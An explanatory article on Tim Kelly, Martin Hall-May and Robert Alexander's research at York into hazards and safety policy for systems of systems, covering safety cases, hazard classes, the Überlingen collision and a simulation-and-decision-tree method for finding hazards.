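# Tim Kelly's work with Martin Hall-May and Robert Alexander on the safety of systems of systems

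## What a system of systems is and how its hazards arise

A system of systems is a set of independently run systems that operate together for a shared purpose. In air traffic control, airlines fly the aircraft while other organisations run the radars and control centres, and all of them depend on one another to keep the aircraft apart. In a networked military unit, reconnaissance aircraft, ground vehicles and command posts exchange information about the enemy and act on what they receive. Under the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839, the combination must provide a capability that no member could achieve alone, while each member remains a useful system with its own management goals and resources. SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, cites this standard in its entry *Systems of Systems (SoS)*.

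From about 2004, Tim Kelly, Robert Alexander and Martin Hall-May, at the University of York, studied how accidents arise in systems of systems and how engineers might foresee them. Kelly was a professor of safety-critical systems engineering there until 2019, when he left for the Church of England, according to *Mentors*, a web page by a researcher he supervised. Alexander's work on finding hazards by simulation was part of the Defence and Aerospace Research Partnership on high-integrity real-time systems (HIRTS DARP). Hall-May and Kelly worked on safety policy, the rules on what the separate systems may and must do.

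In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using Simulation and Machine Learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) acknowledged that "system of systems" was a somewhat controversial term, but gave air traffic control and "network centric warfare" as undisputed examples. In both, the members are mobile, are spread over regions or continents, interact ad hoc, and can do large-scale damage. Each autonomous member is an agent, whether or not a person operates it. Alexander and his co-authors cited the arrival of new kinds of agent, particularly unmanned aircraft, as one reason to make safety a priority. Rae and Alexander (2011) later returned to the question of the term's value in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*

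### Hazards and the safety case

The York researchers took their basic vocabulary from ordinary safety engineering. Alexander, Kelly and the hospital doctor Ruth Alexander-Bown explained it for outsiders in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation*. An accident is an event that does harm, such as a car crash. A hazard is a state of a system that may lead to an accident, such as loss of steering. No firm rule separates one hazard from the next. Engineers impose the category because there are far too many possible accidents, and chains of causes behind them, to treat one by one.

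Hazard analysis means finding hazards and tracing their causes and consequences. Several established methods use guide words, which prompt analysts to think of ways things could go wrong. Patrick Redmond, an Australian air force officer who studied at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of a coolant circuit in his thesis (Redmond (2007), *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*). Applying "none" to "flow" yields "no flow", and the analysts then ask what would happen as a result. A hazard's risk combines its probability with the severity of its consequences.

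The developer of a dangerous system usually has to present a safety case before a regulator will approve it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument is informal and aims at adequate confidence rather than proof. Kelly's best-known work, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), is a way of drawing such arguments so that a reader can see which evidence supports each claim.

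Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly drew a diagram of a safety argument for a hypothetical medical product, artificial platelets that doctors would inject to speed up clotting. The goal at the top is the claim that the risk from all hazards is tolerable. A context box beside it defines "tolerable" as an expectation of less than one accident per million uses, a figure they call arbitrary. The strategy below the goal is to argue over each identified hazard in turn, and each hazard has its own sub-goal below that. The sub-goal about damage to the kidney's membranes is supported by four pieces of evidence: theory, a low-level simulation, animal tests and clinical trials.

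An argument of this form depends on a complete list of hazards. If one is missing, the estimate of total risk may be badly wrong, and the diagram will not reveal the omission. The platelet exercise illustrates this. The three researchers brainstormed eight accident scenarios and seven hazards, then noticed that none of the hazards could lead to one of the accidents, an often fatal condition in which clots form throughout the body. This gap appeared even though they were analysing a single product and could compare it with natural platelets.

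### Hazards that belong to the arrangement

In 2004, Alexander, Hall-May and Kelly defined a system-of-systems hazard as a condition of a configuration of several systems, "physical or otherwise", that can lead to an accident. Alexander and Kelly kept this definition in their later papers. Because the hazard belongs to the configuration, it can exist even when no single system is in a dangerous state. The definition also covers conditions that consist of information, such as a wrong label on a radar display.

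A wrong label of that kind contributed to an accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. An airborne warning and control aircraft (AWACS) was controlling both flights. Redmond, who cites the 2004 York paper for the case, writes that the AWACS correctly identified the helicopters as friendly but that the fighters received them as unidentified. A few lines later he attributes the failure to the AWACS misidentifying the contact, which does not fit his earlier account. An engineer could look for a misidentification inside the AWACS alone, but a correct identification lost on its way to the fighters is a fault in the connection between aircraft. Redmond acknowledges that there were other causes. *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane,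 Rafferty and Stanton, 2012) also uses the shoot-down as an example of an accident in a system of systems.

Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly give two reasons for not simply applying the established methods to a system of systems. One is that the effects of a failure become hard to trace. In a chemical plant, an analyst can draw a boundary, list the components inside it, suppose that one of them fails and follow the consequences through the rest. Even there, the work is difficult enough that most methods deal with only one failure at a time. A system of systems has no fixed boundary. Aircraft routinely enter and leave a controlled region, and a military unit may receive a new air-defence system halfway through its life. Designers of a single machine can keep dangerous parts away from each other, but the members of a military unit move and may group themselves as the situation demands. Incorrect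 information can therefore travel by routes that nobody planned.

The other reason comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that any complex and tightly coupled system can fail catastrophically when several minor failures coincide, even though none of them would have looked alarming beforehand. The York researchers go further, adding that two agents may each do something that is safe on its own but dangerous in combination. Different manufacturers build the members at different times, and different organisations operate them, so a designer may never know clearly which other members will be present.

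Kelly and his co-authors give no argument for their claim that a system of systems is tightly coupled, and I-beams and pipework are a poor model for some of them. Tight coupling in Perrow's sense largely means having little slack, and separately run systems can have plenty. For example, a controller who is short of room can tell an aircraft to circle and wait. But individually safe acts can combine to create a hazard even without tight coupling. Kelly had already noted both difficulties in conventional systems, in work with Wilkinson, and he and his co-authors argue that mobility, changing membership and divided ownership make them worse.

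### The car and the tank

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly give the example of a reconnaissance aircraft in a military unit that spots a civilian car and reports it as an enemy tank.

Whether the aircraft's false report leads to deaths depends on the rest of the system of systems. If no other member has a weapon within reach, no attack can follow. The procedures in force also matter, such as whether a commander may order an attack on one sighting or must wait for another. If a second sighting is necessary, the outcome also depends on timing, because a second patrol may be due in two minutes or in two hours. The human factors considered in the paper include whether the soldiers are relaxed or on edge, whether they believe there is a ceasefire, and whether they want to see the enemy. An analyst who studied only the aircraft could establish how often it mistakes cars for tanks, but not how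 often people die as a result.

This example begins with a mistake, but the group adds that an accident may need no failure at all, because in some states of the whole system the normal behaviour of every member is enough to cause one. They describe this as a kind of "negative emergence". Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that comes from interactions between its members and cannot be found by examining any one of them. It is negative here because it is harmful. The system has so many possible states that the dangerous ones, and the paths into them, are hard to find by reasoning alone, so the group turned to simulation.

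They narrowed the task by leaving out hazards confined to one member. If an aircraft's engine fails and the aircraft crashes into the ground, that is a hazard of the aircraft, and existing techniques handle it relatively well. The platelets again illustrate the reason for this distinction. A platelet that strays into the wrong tissue could in principle detect this and destroy itself. An oversized clot involves many platelets, and only something with an overview of them could detect it, so it is much harder to argue convincingly that the designers have dealt with it. The exclusion is a sensible division of labour, but one member's failure can also endanger others. The same engine failure may force a pilot to descend through other traffic, in which case it belongs in the system-of-systems analysis.

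### Sorting the hazards that remain

Redmond draws nearly the same boundary. He counts single-system hazards among the hazards of a system of systems but leaves them to ordinary analysis, and calls all the others emergent. His reasoning is that joining systems together adds no new source of energy and therefore no new kind of accident, only new ways for the old ones to happen. A destroyer can fire a missile at the wrong target by itself. Once it takes target data from an observer aircraft, it can also do so because the data are wrong. (This works only if the accidents are described broadly enough: a collision between two members has to count as something each could already have suffered alone.)

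Redmond then divides emergent hazards into three classes, reconfiguration, integration and interoperability, and divides integration hazards into three further types. Ali and Punnekkat (2023), in *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation in Underground Mine*, credit the scheme to "Patrick et al.", but Patrick is Redmond's first name, and the scheme appears in his 2007 thesis. Redmond drew on York work to describe what systems of systems are like, but the scheme is not a York proposal.

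| Class | How the hazard arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconfiguration | The whole passes from one state or membership to another | A command centre takes over an interceptor missile, unaware that another centre has put it into a maintenance state, and tries to launch it |
| Integration: interface | A failure in one system reaches another over a defined link | A fighter receives a wrong identification by radio |
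| Integration: proximity | One system affects another nearby by some other route | Radio emissions corrupt a neighbour's data signals |
| Integration: resource | Systems need more of something than there is, or claim the same part of it | Too many unmanned aircraft share the available bandwidth, and some lose contact |
| Interoperability | The receiver of a message takes it in a sense the sender did not intend | One system measures bearings from true north, another from due east |

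The classes can overlap in practice. The false report of a tank is an interface hazard if it simply travels down a data link. It is an interoperability hazard if the aircraft reports a "possible" tank and the gunners' display has no way to show uncertainty. If the vehicle that would have checked the report has just left the unit, reconfiguration also contributes. Redmond states that the vast majority of system-of-systems hazards are integration hazards, but gives no count.

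The scheme is good at showing which hazards a given method can identify. By Redmond's definitions, only interface hazards require a system to fail or perform below its specification, and they are the only class for which he developed a technique. Ali and Punnekkat worked on a mine where driverless ore carriers were to share a tunnel with manned trucks. Their tool traces faults from one system to the next. For example, a wrong command from the traffic management system sends a manned truck into the driverless zone, where it may collide with a carrier. Both approaches need a fault to start from, so they cannot identify the hazards that most worried the York group, in which an accident happens even though every member system behaves normally.

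## Writing safety rules for independently run systems

Repairing faults will not prevent an accident that can happen while every member of a system of systems works normally. The members have to behave differently, but no single organisation designs or commands them all. In *Defining and Decomposing Safety Policy for Systems of Systems*, Hall-May and Kelly (2005) proposed binding every member to a safety policy. In *Structuring Safety Policy Decomposition*, they wrote that the policy's rules govern agents' behaviour so that the agents do not cause accidents.

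Their first example is a mother who sends her child to the corner shop for milk. She tells the child not to talk to strangers and to use the pedestrian crossing. The first rule limits what the child may do, and the second imposes a duty. Both still apply if the child is buying bread or eggs, or going somewhere else, because they concern the dangers of the street rather than the purpose of the trip. The example illustrates the difference between a mission, which sets out what an agent should achieve, and a policy, which limits how the agent may achieve it.

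Even the mother's rules assume that the child can recognise a crossing and, where necessary, operate it. Similarly, a policy limits a system of systems to agents that can follow it. Owners may have to modify old machines or retrain their staff, and designers of new machines have to treat the policy as a requirement. Hall-May and Kelly complained that the policy documents of their day often confused rules for agents with design requirements.

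People make up for badly written rules. A pilot can work out what a vague instruction probably meant, and can often find a sensible way to live with one that is too strict. In 2005, the designers of an unmanned aircraft could not count on its software to do the same, so Hall-May and Kelly wanted a way to turn broad safety goals into rules precise enough for either a person or a machine to follow.

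### From "no collisions" to single rules

Hall-May and Kelly tried their method on the UK's Rules of the Air, which set out how pilots should fly safely among other traffic but do not include the reasoning behind each rule. They worked backwards from the rules to recover that reasoning, assuming that every rule served the single goal of avoiding collisions in civil aviation. They drew the result in GSN, with the broad goal at the top and individual rules at the bottom.

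The first step divides the goal into avoiding collisions with other aircraft and avoiding collisions with the ground or objects fixed to it. The next step sets out the pilot's part in avoiding other aircraft. He must stay aware of them, help their pilots to be aware of his aircraft, and control it well enough to manoeuvre out of the way. Below that level, Hall-May and Kelly used a few patterns for breaking a goal into smaller ones. The figures in the following examples are the ones they printed, based on a 2003 edition of the regulations, and are not a guide to current law.

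One pattern divides a goal according to what agents can do. For example, pilots should fly at a height that minimizes encounters with other aircraft, but they can follow a precise rule about height only if they can measure it. Pilots with instruments therefore choose a flight level according to their magnetic track, the direction of travel relative to magnetic north. They use the "Quadrantal Rule" below 24,500 feet and the "Semicircular Rule" otherwise, although the diagram has "below 24500" for both, apparently by mistake. For pilots without instruments, who are least able to judge their height, the diagram only repeats the original goal of flying at an appropriate level.

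Another pattern assigns parts of a goal to agents that must cooperate. For example, when one aircraft overtakes another, the pilot behind must alter course to the right and keep clear, while the one in front has right of way. Neither rule is much use alone, because the pilot in front can safely hold course only if the one behind gives way.

A milestone is a state that an agent must reach before it can meet the goal. For example, the regulations forbid flying in poor weather, and a pilot can avoid poor weather only by knowing what the weather will be. Hall-May and Kelly therefore include a rule that the pilot must obtain a forecast before take-off. A second rule forbids take-off if the forecast for the destination at the time of arrival shows visibility below 10 km or a cloud ceiling below 1,500 feet.

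They then changed the milestone from something the pilot reaches once to something he must maintain. He now has to request an updated forecast every two hours, and the diagram records the assumption that this is often enough. But a ban on take-off doesn't cover a pilot already in the air, who could land at the next opportunity, return to his starting point, or ask air traffic control for instructions. Hall-May and Kelly's diagram requires him to land at the nearest aerodrome as soon as possible if the destination's forecast falls below the same limits. It sets no condition on the weather at that aerodrome, which might be just as bad.

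The remaining pattern divides a goal into cases. For the goal that pilots must be able to see far enough ahead, the cases are kinds of airspace. Hall-May and Kelly separate airspace under air traffic control from the rest, then divide controlled airspace into classes. Class A has no minimum visibility. Elsewhere, their diagram also divides airspace by height, with a minimum of 5 km below 1,000 feet and 8 km above. The cases are disjoint (an aircraft can be in only one at a time) provided that no region has two classes.

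Right of way is harder because more than one situation can apply at once. The diagram lists five: movement on the ground, converging paths, a head-on approach, overtaking and landing. An aircraft on final approach that is catching up with a slower one ahead must give way under the overtaking rule but has right of way under the landing rule. Hall-May and Kelly conclude that whoever writes a policy must add a rule for any such overlap, though their diagram does not include one.

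An author can also divide the action a goal requires, instead of the conditions in which it applies. Some of the resulting rules are linked, meaning that the goal depends on all of them. For example, a pilot must both look out for other aircraft and make his own noticeable. Other rules are convergent, meaning that each can achieve the goal on its own. A driver can signal a turn with an indicator or an arm, although other road users are more likely to miss an arm signal.

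Hall-May and Kelly describe the patterns as advisory. Two people could start from the same goal, choose different patterns and arrive at different policies that both work.

### What the method took from KAOS

The patterns are adapted from KAOS, a method for breaking requirements into sub-goals. KAOS lets engineers write goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Van Lamsweerde (2001), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, gives the milestone pattern in this form:

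- Goal: P ⇒ ◇Q (whenever P is true, Q will be true sooner or later)
- First sub-goal: P ⇒ ◇R
- Second sub-goal: R ⇒ ◇Q

If P always leads to a milestone R, and R always leads to Q, then P always leads to Q, whatever the letters stand for. Once someone has proved this, other engineers can rely on it whenever their goals fit the pattern.

A proved pattern can also expose a missing sub-goal. Van Lamsweerde's example is a railway on which a train in one block of track must eventually reach the next. Two sub-goals are easy to think of. The signal must eventually change to "go", and a train with a "go" signal must eventually move forward. The KAOS case pattern requires a third, that the train stays in its block until it enters the next one. Without this, the train could back out before the signal changed, and the other two sub-goals would no longer guarantee that it moved forward.

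Hall-May and Kelly gave up this kind of proof. Their goals are in ordinary language, and they did not think they could translate safety goals unambiguously from one level to the next. They chose GSN because it shows the assumptions and the reason for each division, so other people can challenge them. They thought KAOS lacked this, but KAOS does include assumptions. Van Lamsweerde explains that engineers must prove each goal from the requirements, stated assumptions about the environment, and facts about the domain.

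The goal of the weather rules is to avoid flying in poor weather, but they cover only the forecast for the destination. A pilot could obey them and still meet a storm on the way. Anyone trying to prove that the rules achieve the goal would have found this gap. The GSN diagram records an assumption that the forecast gives the pilot enough information, but a reader can accept that and still overlook the weather along the route.

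Hall-May and Kelly also lost the use of other KAOS techniques. Van Lamsweerde describes formal ways to find obstacles (circumstances that would prevent a goal from being met) and conflicts between goals. Such conflicts were the difficulty with the right-of-way cases, and Hall-May and Kelly left detecting them to future work. They might have been able to combine the two approaches, since the formal part of KAOS is optional and engineers typically use it only for critical parts of a system.

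### The collision at Überlingen

Hall-May and Kelly cited a mid-air collision near Überlingen in southern Germany as evidence that loose rules can be dangerous. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels were on crossing paths at the same height, about 36,000 feet. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both, and one controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. Technical work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict warnings on his screen.

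The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Just as he finished speaking, the automatic collision avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew were already descending and kept descending, and the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

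The BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. As deeper causes, it found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the air navigation company's managers had for years tolerated having only one controller at work during quiet periods of the night.

Hall-May and Kelly thought that both aircraft were "ostensibly operating according to policy" and that the policy had apparently not been restrictive enough. Part of the BFU's analysis supports them. The BFU thought international guidance should not have left pilots free to use their own judgement after a TCAS instruction.

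However, the Tupolev operator's manual already contained a strict rule against manoeuvres that contradicted TCAS. It also described following air traffic control's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. When the controller and TCAS disagreed, the crew could not follow both parts of the manual. They needed a clear order of priority, much like the extra rule that Hall-May and Kelly called for where right-of-way cases overlap. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so was too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now agrees that TCAS comes first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's training website.

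The accident also exposes a weakness in the reconstructed Rules of the Air. Each crew knew about the other aircraft and could manoeuvre, so both had the awareness and control that the diagram requires of pilots, but they still descended at the same time. Right-of-way rules should coordinate such movements, but the BFU concluded that they had "no practical significance" here. The aircraft were approaching each other at more than 700 knots in the dark, and neither crew could judge the other's path by eye in time.

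Another rule failed because it depended on a message. Under ICAO procedures, a controller should not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a TCAS instruction. The Boeing's crew did not report their instruction until 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and the controller did not hear the report.

### How policies go wrong

Hall-May and Kelly expected policies to fail as systems of systems changed. A new member may have abilities that the rule writers did not consider, and an old member may leave and take away something that others relied on. Überlingen had elements of both. TCAS had been compulsory in Europe for only about two years, and the rules for pilots did not yet adequately cover its use. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict developing and tried to warn Zurich by telephone but could not get through.

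Hall-May and Kelly preferred to allow for change through a systematic process for recognising changes and revising the rules, rather than by keeping the rules loose. They also warned against writing a rule for a particular make and model of aircraft, since it will become outdated when that aircraft is replaced. A rule should leave each agent to work out how to comply.

That freedom creates a different danger, because agents may interpret the same rule differently. Precise wording helps, but adding enough technical detail to remove every ambiguity would tie the rule to particular machines again. Hall-May and Kelly therefore called for "policy failure analysis", which would try to predict how agents might misinterpret a rule. They did not work out a procedure for it, but they pointed to earlier work on testing safety arguments by arguing against them.

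Even if everyone follows the policy, a system of systems may not be acceptably safe, and one broken rule does not necessarily make it unsafe. Missing a forecast update, for example, may matter much less than ignoring another aircraft's right of way. A simple compliance check does not show how much each rule contributes to safety, or how far agents can trust one another. Getting revised rules to many separate organisations is also difficult. Hall-May and Kelly thought simulation was the only reasonable way to evaluate a policy under these conditions.

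### Modelling the agents before writing the rules

To write good rules, an author needs to know what the agents can do, what information they have and how they affect one another. In *Using Agent-Based Modelling Approaches*, a paper on developing safety policy, Hall-May and Kelly (2006) proposed modelling these first. They borrowed techniques from research on multi-agent systems, although much of that research concerned software that could do no physical harm, and one paper they discussed treated the cancellation of a meeting as catastrophic.

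The same paper, by David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, argued that people could not reasonably be expected to write enough safety conditions to determine an agent's correct behaviour completely. Hall-May and Kelly agreed, but replied that a safety policy only has to rule out dangerous behaviour. Writing such a policy is a smaller task, but its rules can still hinder the mission. For example, an obligation to wait before firing may give the enemy time to escape.

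Their example is a military operation against guerrillas. An unmanned aircraft finds targets, artillery suppresses them, and helicopters bring infantry to finish the attack. A theatre command keeps a shared picture of the situation, which the other agents update and consult.

They model this operation from three viewpoints. The agent viewpoint covers each agent's abilities, tasks and planned communications. In the example, it shows that the infantry and helicopters have no direct contact with the artillery, so the artillery could fire on a target just as the infantry arrive. Hall-May and Kelly derived four rules to prevent this:

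- The infantry must report their location to theatre command at least every ten minutes.
- The artillery must not fire on the infantry's last known location.
- The artillery must alert theatre command at least ten minutes before an attack.
- The infantry must stay away from any area marked as a current artillery target.

They give no reason for choosing ten minutes. A helicopter flying at 200 km/h covers more than 30 km in that time, so the infantry's last known location may be of little use while the infantry are in the air. On foot, the infantry would cover less than a kilometre, which may not be enough to escape an area that has just become a target.

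The domain viewpoint records what the agents' shared terms mean. "Target", for example, has many definitions, and two agents may use the word without realising that they mean different things. Hall-May and Kelly compare this with the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that flew too close to Mars because of confusion between metric and imperial units. In their military example, helicopters could take troops to the wrong place because of a misunderstanding about how the system represents locations.

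The causal viewpoint traces the influences on each decision, including chance events and failures. Hall-May and Kelly drew these in a multi-agent influence diagram, which is a type of network. The artillery's decision to fire depends indirectly on what the unmanned aircraft detects, so a faulty sensor, a lost message or an outdated shared picture could mislead the gunners. Hall-May and Kelly concluded that the policy should require some cross-checking of a target before the artillery fires, but they did not publish that part of the policy.

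The network is also a reason to doubt the four rules protecting the infantry, because they all depend on information passing through theatre command. If its shared picture stopped updating, the artillery might not know where the infantry were, and the infantry might not know where the artillery was about to fire.

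## Searching for hazards by simulation

A simulation could test whether Hall-May and Kelly's four rules would still protect the infantry if theatre command's shared picture failed. In a multi-agent simulation, each aircraft, gun or command post is an agent with its own abilities and rules of behaviour, and their interactions determine the course of the battle.

In July 2005, Alexander, Hall-May, Despotou and Kelly presented a workshop paper called *Towards Using Simulation to Evaluate Safety Policy for Systems of Systems*. They proposed breaking a safety policy down into rules that a machine could interpret and building those rules into simulated agents. The agents had a simple blackboard design, in which all of an agent's parts can read and change a shared store of data. An engineer could then run the same mission with and without a particular rule, or repeat it with some messages failing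 to arrive, and compare the accidents.

The engineer would still have to decide which failures to try. In 2006, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly published a five-step method for searching through large numbers of them.

### From a model to a set of rules

Engineers first build a model in which each major member of the system of systems is an agent, then give the agents a mission in a simulated environment with terrain and enemy forces. A model built to predict performance may reproduce only what the system is supposed to do, but Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly needed one that also reproduced how the system does it. For example, if every simulated agent automatically has all the information the others have, an engineer cannot find out what happens when a radio message is lost. The researchers therefore gave communications, operating procedures and safety policy priority over the inner workings of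 each agent, which they expected engineers to understand already.

The second step is to specify deviations, which are the failures and other departures from expected behaviour that engineers will deliberately put into the simulation. The engineers first list the channels through which agents can affect each other, such as a network cable, a radio link or the airspace two aircraft share. They then apply seven guide words to each channel. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly took these words from HAZOP, a method used in the chemical industry, and SHARD, a method for computer systems. The examples below, which are not theirs, concern an unmanned aircraft that has to report when artillery has weakened an enemy position, so that helicopters can fly in.

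| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The interaction does not happen | The aircraft sends no report |
| Commission | It happens when nobody expects it | The aircraft reports on a position that the artillery has not attacked |
| Early | It happens too early | The report arrives while the enemy is still strong |
| Late | It happens too late | The report arrives after the enemy has recovered |
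| Too much | Some quantity in it is too high | The report overstates the damage |
| Too little | Some quantity in it is too low | The report understates the damage |
| Conflicting | It conflicts with another interaction on the channel | A second aircraft reports that the enemy is still strong |

Each deviation consists of one agent failing in one way on one channel.

In the third step, the engineers run the simulation with different combinations of deviations. They can rarely try them all, because each additional deviation doubles the number of combinations, and 30 deviations give more than a billion. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly recommended starting with the smallest combinations, since many failures are unlikely to happen at once.

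The fourth step is machine learning. For each run, the learning program receives a list of the deviations that were present and the accidents that happened, and it looks for a relationship between them. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly wanted a description that people could study rather than predictions for new runs, so they chose a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. A neural network could also find a relationship, but an engineer could not easily see from its numerical weights which failures mattered. Their program used C4.5, an algorithm that builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the outcomes. C4.5 was fast, and reliable versions were easy to obtain.

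Finally, the engineers look at runs that fit each rule to find out why the accident happened, and discard rules that merely reflect a quirk of the simulation. For the rest, they decide whether the hazard is serious and plausible enough to act on, and what to do about it.

Other researchers had already used simulation in safety work. Blom and his colleagues, for example, ran large numbers of randomised simulations to estimate the overall safety of air traffic operations. The York method instead uses simulation to look for the circumstances that lead to each kind of accident.

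### The military case study

Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly tried the method on a military unit much like the one in Hall-May and Kelly's example. Several unmanned aircraft (UAVs) fly fixed search paths, the guns are also unmanned, and the helicopters wait until the UAVs report that the enemy is weak enough. The enemy positions do not move.

The model included 18 possible failures, such as a UAV losing its communications or a gun's shots falling to the north-west of its target. Each could be present or absent, which gave 262,144 combinations. The researchers ran them all, studied the results by hand and identified three hazards:

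- Friendly forces are in the field of fire of inaccurate artillery.
- A UAV in shared airspace cannot detect other aircraft.
- A helicopter comes within range of a strong enemy unit's anti-aircraft weapons.

They then tested whether the learning program could produce rules covering the same hazards from a small part of the data, since nobody could run every combination for a larger system. They gave it only the first 8,000 runs. They listed 36 possible accidents, such as a collision between two particular UAVs, and planned a separate tree for each. Only eight of these accidents occurred in those runs, but each hazard could cause at least one of the eight. The researchers concluded that the learned rules covered all three hazards.

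The tree for a collision between UAVs 1 and 4 has a single test. The two collide if UAV 4 has lost the sensors that detect other aircraft, and otherwise they do not.

The tree for artillery fire hitting helicopter 1 is more complicated:

- If UAV 2 has lost its communications, the helicopter is safe.
- If neither UAV 2 nor UAV 4 has lost them, the helicopter is also safe.
- If only UAV 4 has lost them, the outcome depends on gun 3. The gun hits the helicopter if it is firing accurately or if its shots spread widely. It misses if its shots fall to the north-west without spreading.

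Surprisingly, a second communications failure makes the helicopter safer. The researchers found out why by watching some of the runs. When UAV 4 stops communicating, the unit discovers the enemy positions in a different order, so the guns fire on them and the helicopters fly out in a different order too. Gun 3 can then fire on a position while helicopter 1 is there. If UAV 2 stops communicating too, the order changes again and helicopter 1 escapes.

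The researchers pointed out that this coincidence is less unlikely than it looks, because the guns and helicopters all concentrate on the same few places soon after the UAVs find the enemy. They also noticed that UAV 4's path covered many enemy positions, and suggested dividing the search more evenly, perhaps by adding another UAV.

That would make the unit less dependent on one aircraft, but a gun could still fire at where a helicopter had landed. Hall-May and Kelly's rule against firing on the infantry's last known location addresses this danger more directly, if the location is up to date.

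The tree is also a poor match for the hazard it supposedly covers. The hazard concerns inaccurate artillery, but in the most probable learned rule for this accident, gun 3 is working properly. The researchers counted a hazard as covered if a rule led to the right kind of accident. They left open whether an engineer reading the rules would discover the hazard itself or only learn that the accident could happen.

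### Checking the figures

Before training each tree, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly removed every run that contained other accidents but not the one they wanted to explain. Only 192 of the 8,000 runs had no accident. For the collision between UAVs 1 and 4, they kept those 192 and the 2,048 runs with the collision, and removed the other 5,760.

With so few safe runs, a program could score well by always choosing the more common outcome. The last column of the following table shows that score, calculated from the counts in the 2006 paper, which does not report it.

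| Accident | Runs with the accident | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fire hits helicopter 1 | 6,657 | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Enemy fire hits helicopter 2 | 6,966 | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Enemy fire hits helicopter 3 | 6,738 | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Enemy fire hits helicopter 4 | 6,842 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Artillery hits helicopter 1 | 14 | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| Artillery hits helicopter 3 | 14 | 99.5% | 93.2% |
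| UAVs 1 and 4 collide | 2,048 | 100% | 91.4% |
| UAVs 4 and 3 collide | 3,904 | 100% | 95.3% |

For enemy fire on helicopter 1, always predicting "accident" is more accurate than using the tree. This should be impossible on the training data, because C4.5 ends each branch with the most common outcome among the runs that reach it. The 96.7% is probably a misprint or comes from another test. For the other three helicopters, the trees make about 50 to 60 mistakes each, compared with 192 for the constant prediction. However, each of the four enemy fire trees has 42 to 56 rules, which makes them much harder to read than the other trees.

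Removing so many runs also makes the rules look more certain than they are. The rule for UAVs 1 and 4 is correct in all 2,240 remaining runs, but UAV 4 may have lost its sensors in many of the removed runs without hitting UAV 1. The tree for artillery fire on helicopter 1 is based on 206 runs, only 14 of which contain the accident.

The results seem to contradict the researchers' statement that most of the 8,000 runs included only small numbers of failures. UAVs 4 and 3 collided in 3,904 runs, and the tree for this collision has a single test, so the same failure must have been present in all of them. If the researchers had started with the smallest combinations, as they recommended, no failure could have been present in more than 3,214 of the first 8,000 runs. Several of the failures would each have occurred in exactly 3,904 runs if the computer had treated the 18 failures as the digits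 of a binary number and counted up from zero. In that case, five of the failures never occurred in the training data, and the average run had more than six. That would help to explain why so few runs were safe.

### Deciding what is too improbable

The researchers did not want engineers to spend time on accidents that would almost never happen. They assumed that each failure had a probability of 0.001 of being present in any given run of the scenario, and that the failures were independent. They discarded any rule with a probability below 10⁻¹¹. Of the 137 rules that led to an accident, 81 remained.

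Under these assumptions, three particular failures coincide with a probability of about 10⁻⁹, and four with a probability of about 10⁻¹². A rule therefore survives only if it requires three failures or fewer. Of the 262,144 possible combinations, 988 have three failures or fewer: one with none, 18 with one, 153 with two and 816 with three.

The threshold came from the nuclear industry, where it was 10⁻⁷ per year of operation, or about 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The researchers applied it to each run of the scenario instead. Converting a rate per hour to a probability per mission requires knowing how long the mission lasts. Confusing the two may not matter much here, because the threshold would have to be about ten times lower to admit combinations of four failures, or about a hundred times higher to exclude combinations of three.

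The assumption that failures are independent is a more serious problem. If an enemy jammer has one chance in a thousand of silencing four UAVs at once, the calculation treats this as four separate failures and gives it a probability of 10⁻¹², which is a billion times too low. The researchers acknowledged that failures in systems of systems often have common causes, and that one failure may cause another or reduce its effects. They considered their assumptions good enough for an illustration, but an engineer who used them on a real system could dismiss some of the most important accidents as too unlikely.

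None of the rules that led to an accident had a probability above 0.001, so each required at least one failure. The York group had feared that accidents could happen while every member worked normally, but this case study could hardly test for this, because the scenario was always the same and only one of the 262,144 combinations had no failures.

### Later additions

Alexander developed the method further in his 2007 doctoral thesis, *Using Simulation for Systems of Systems Hazard Analysis*. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly summarised the new version in 2008. Alexander and Kelly wrote about the subject again in *Supporting Systems of Systems Hazard Analysis Using Multi-Agent Simulation*, a 2013 article in *Safety Science*.

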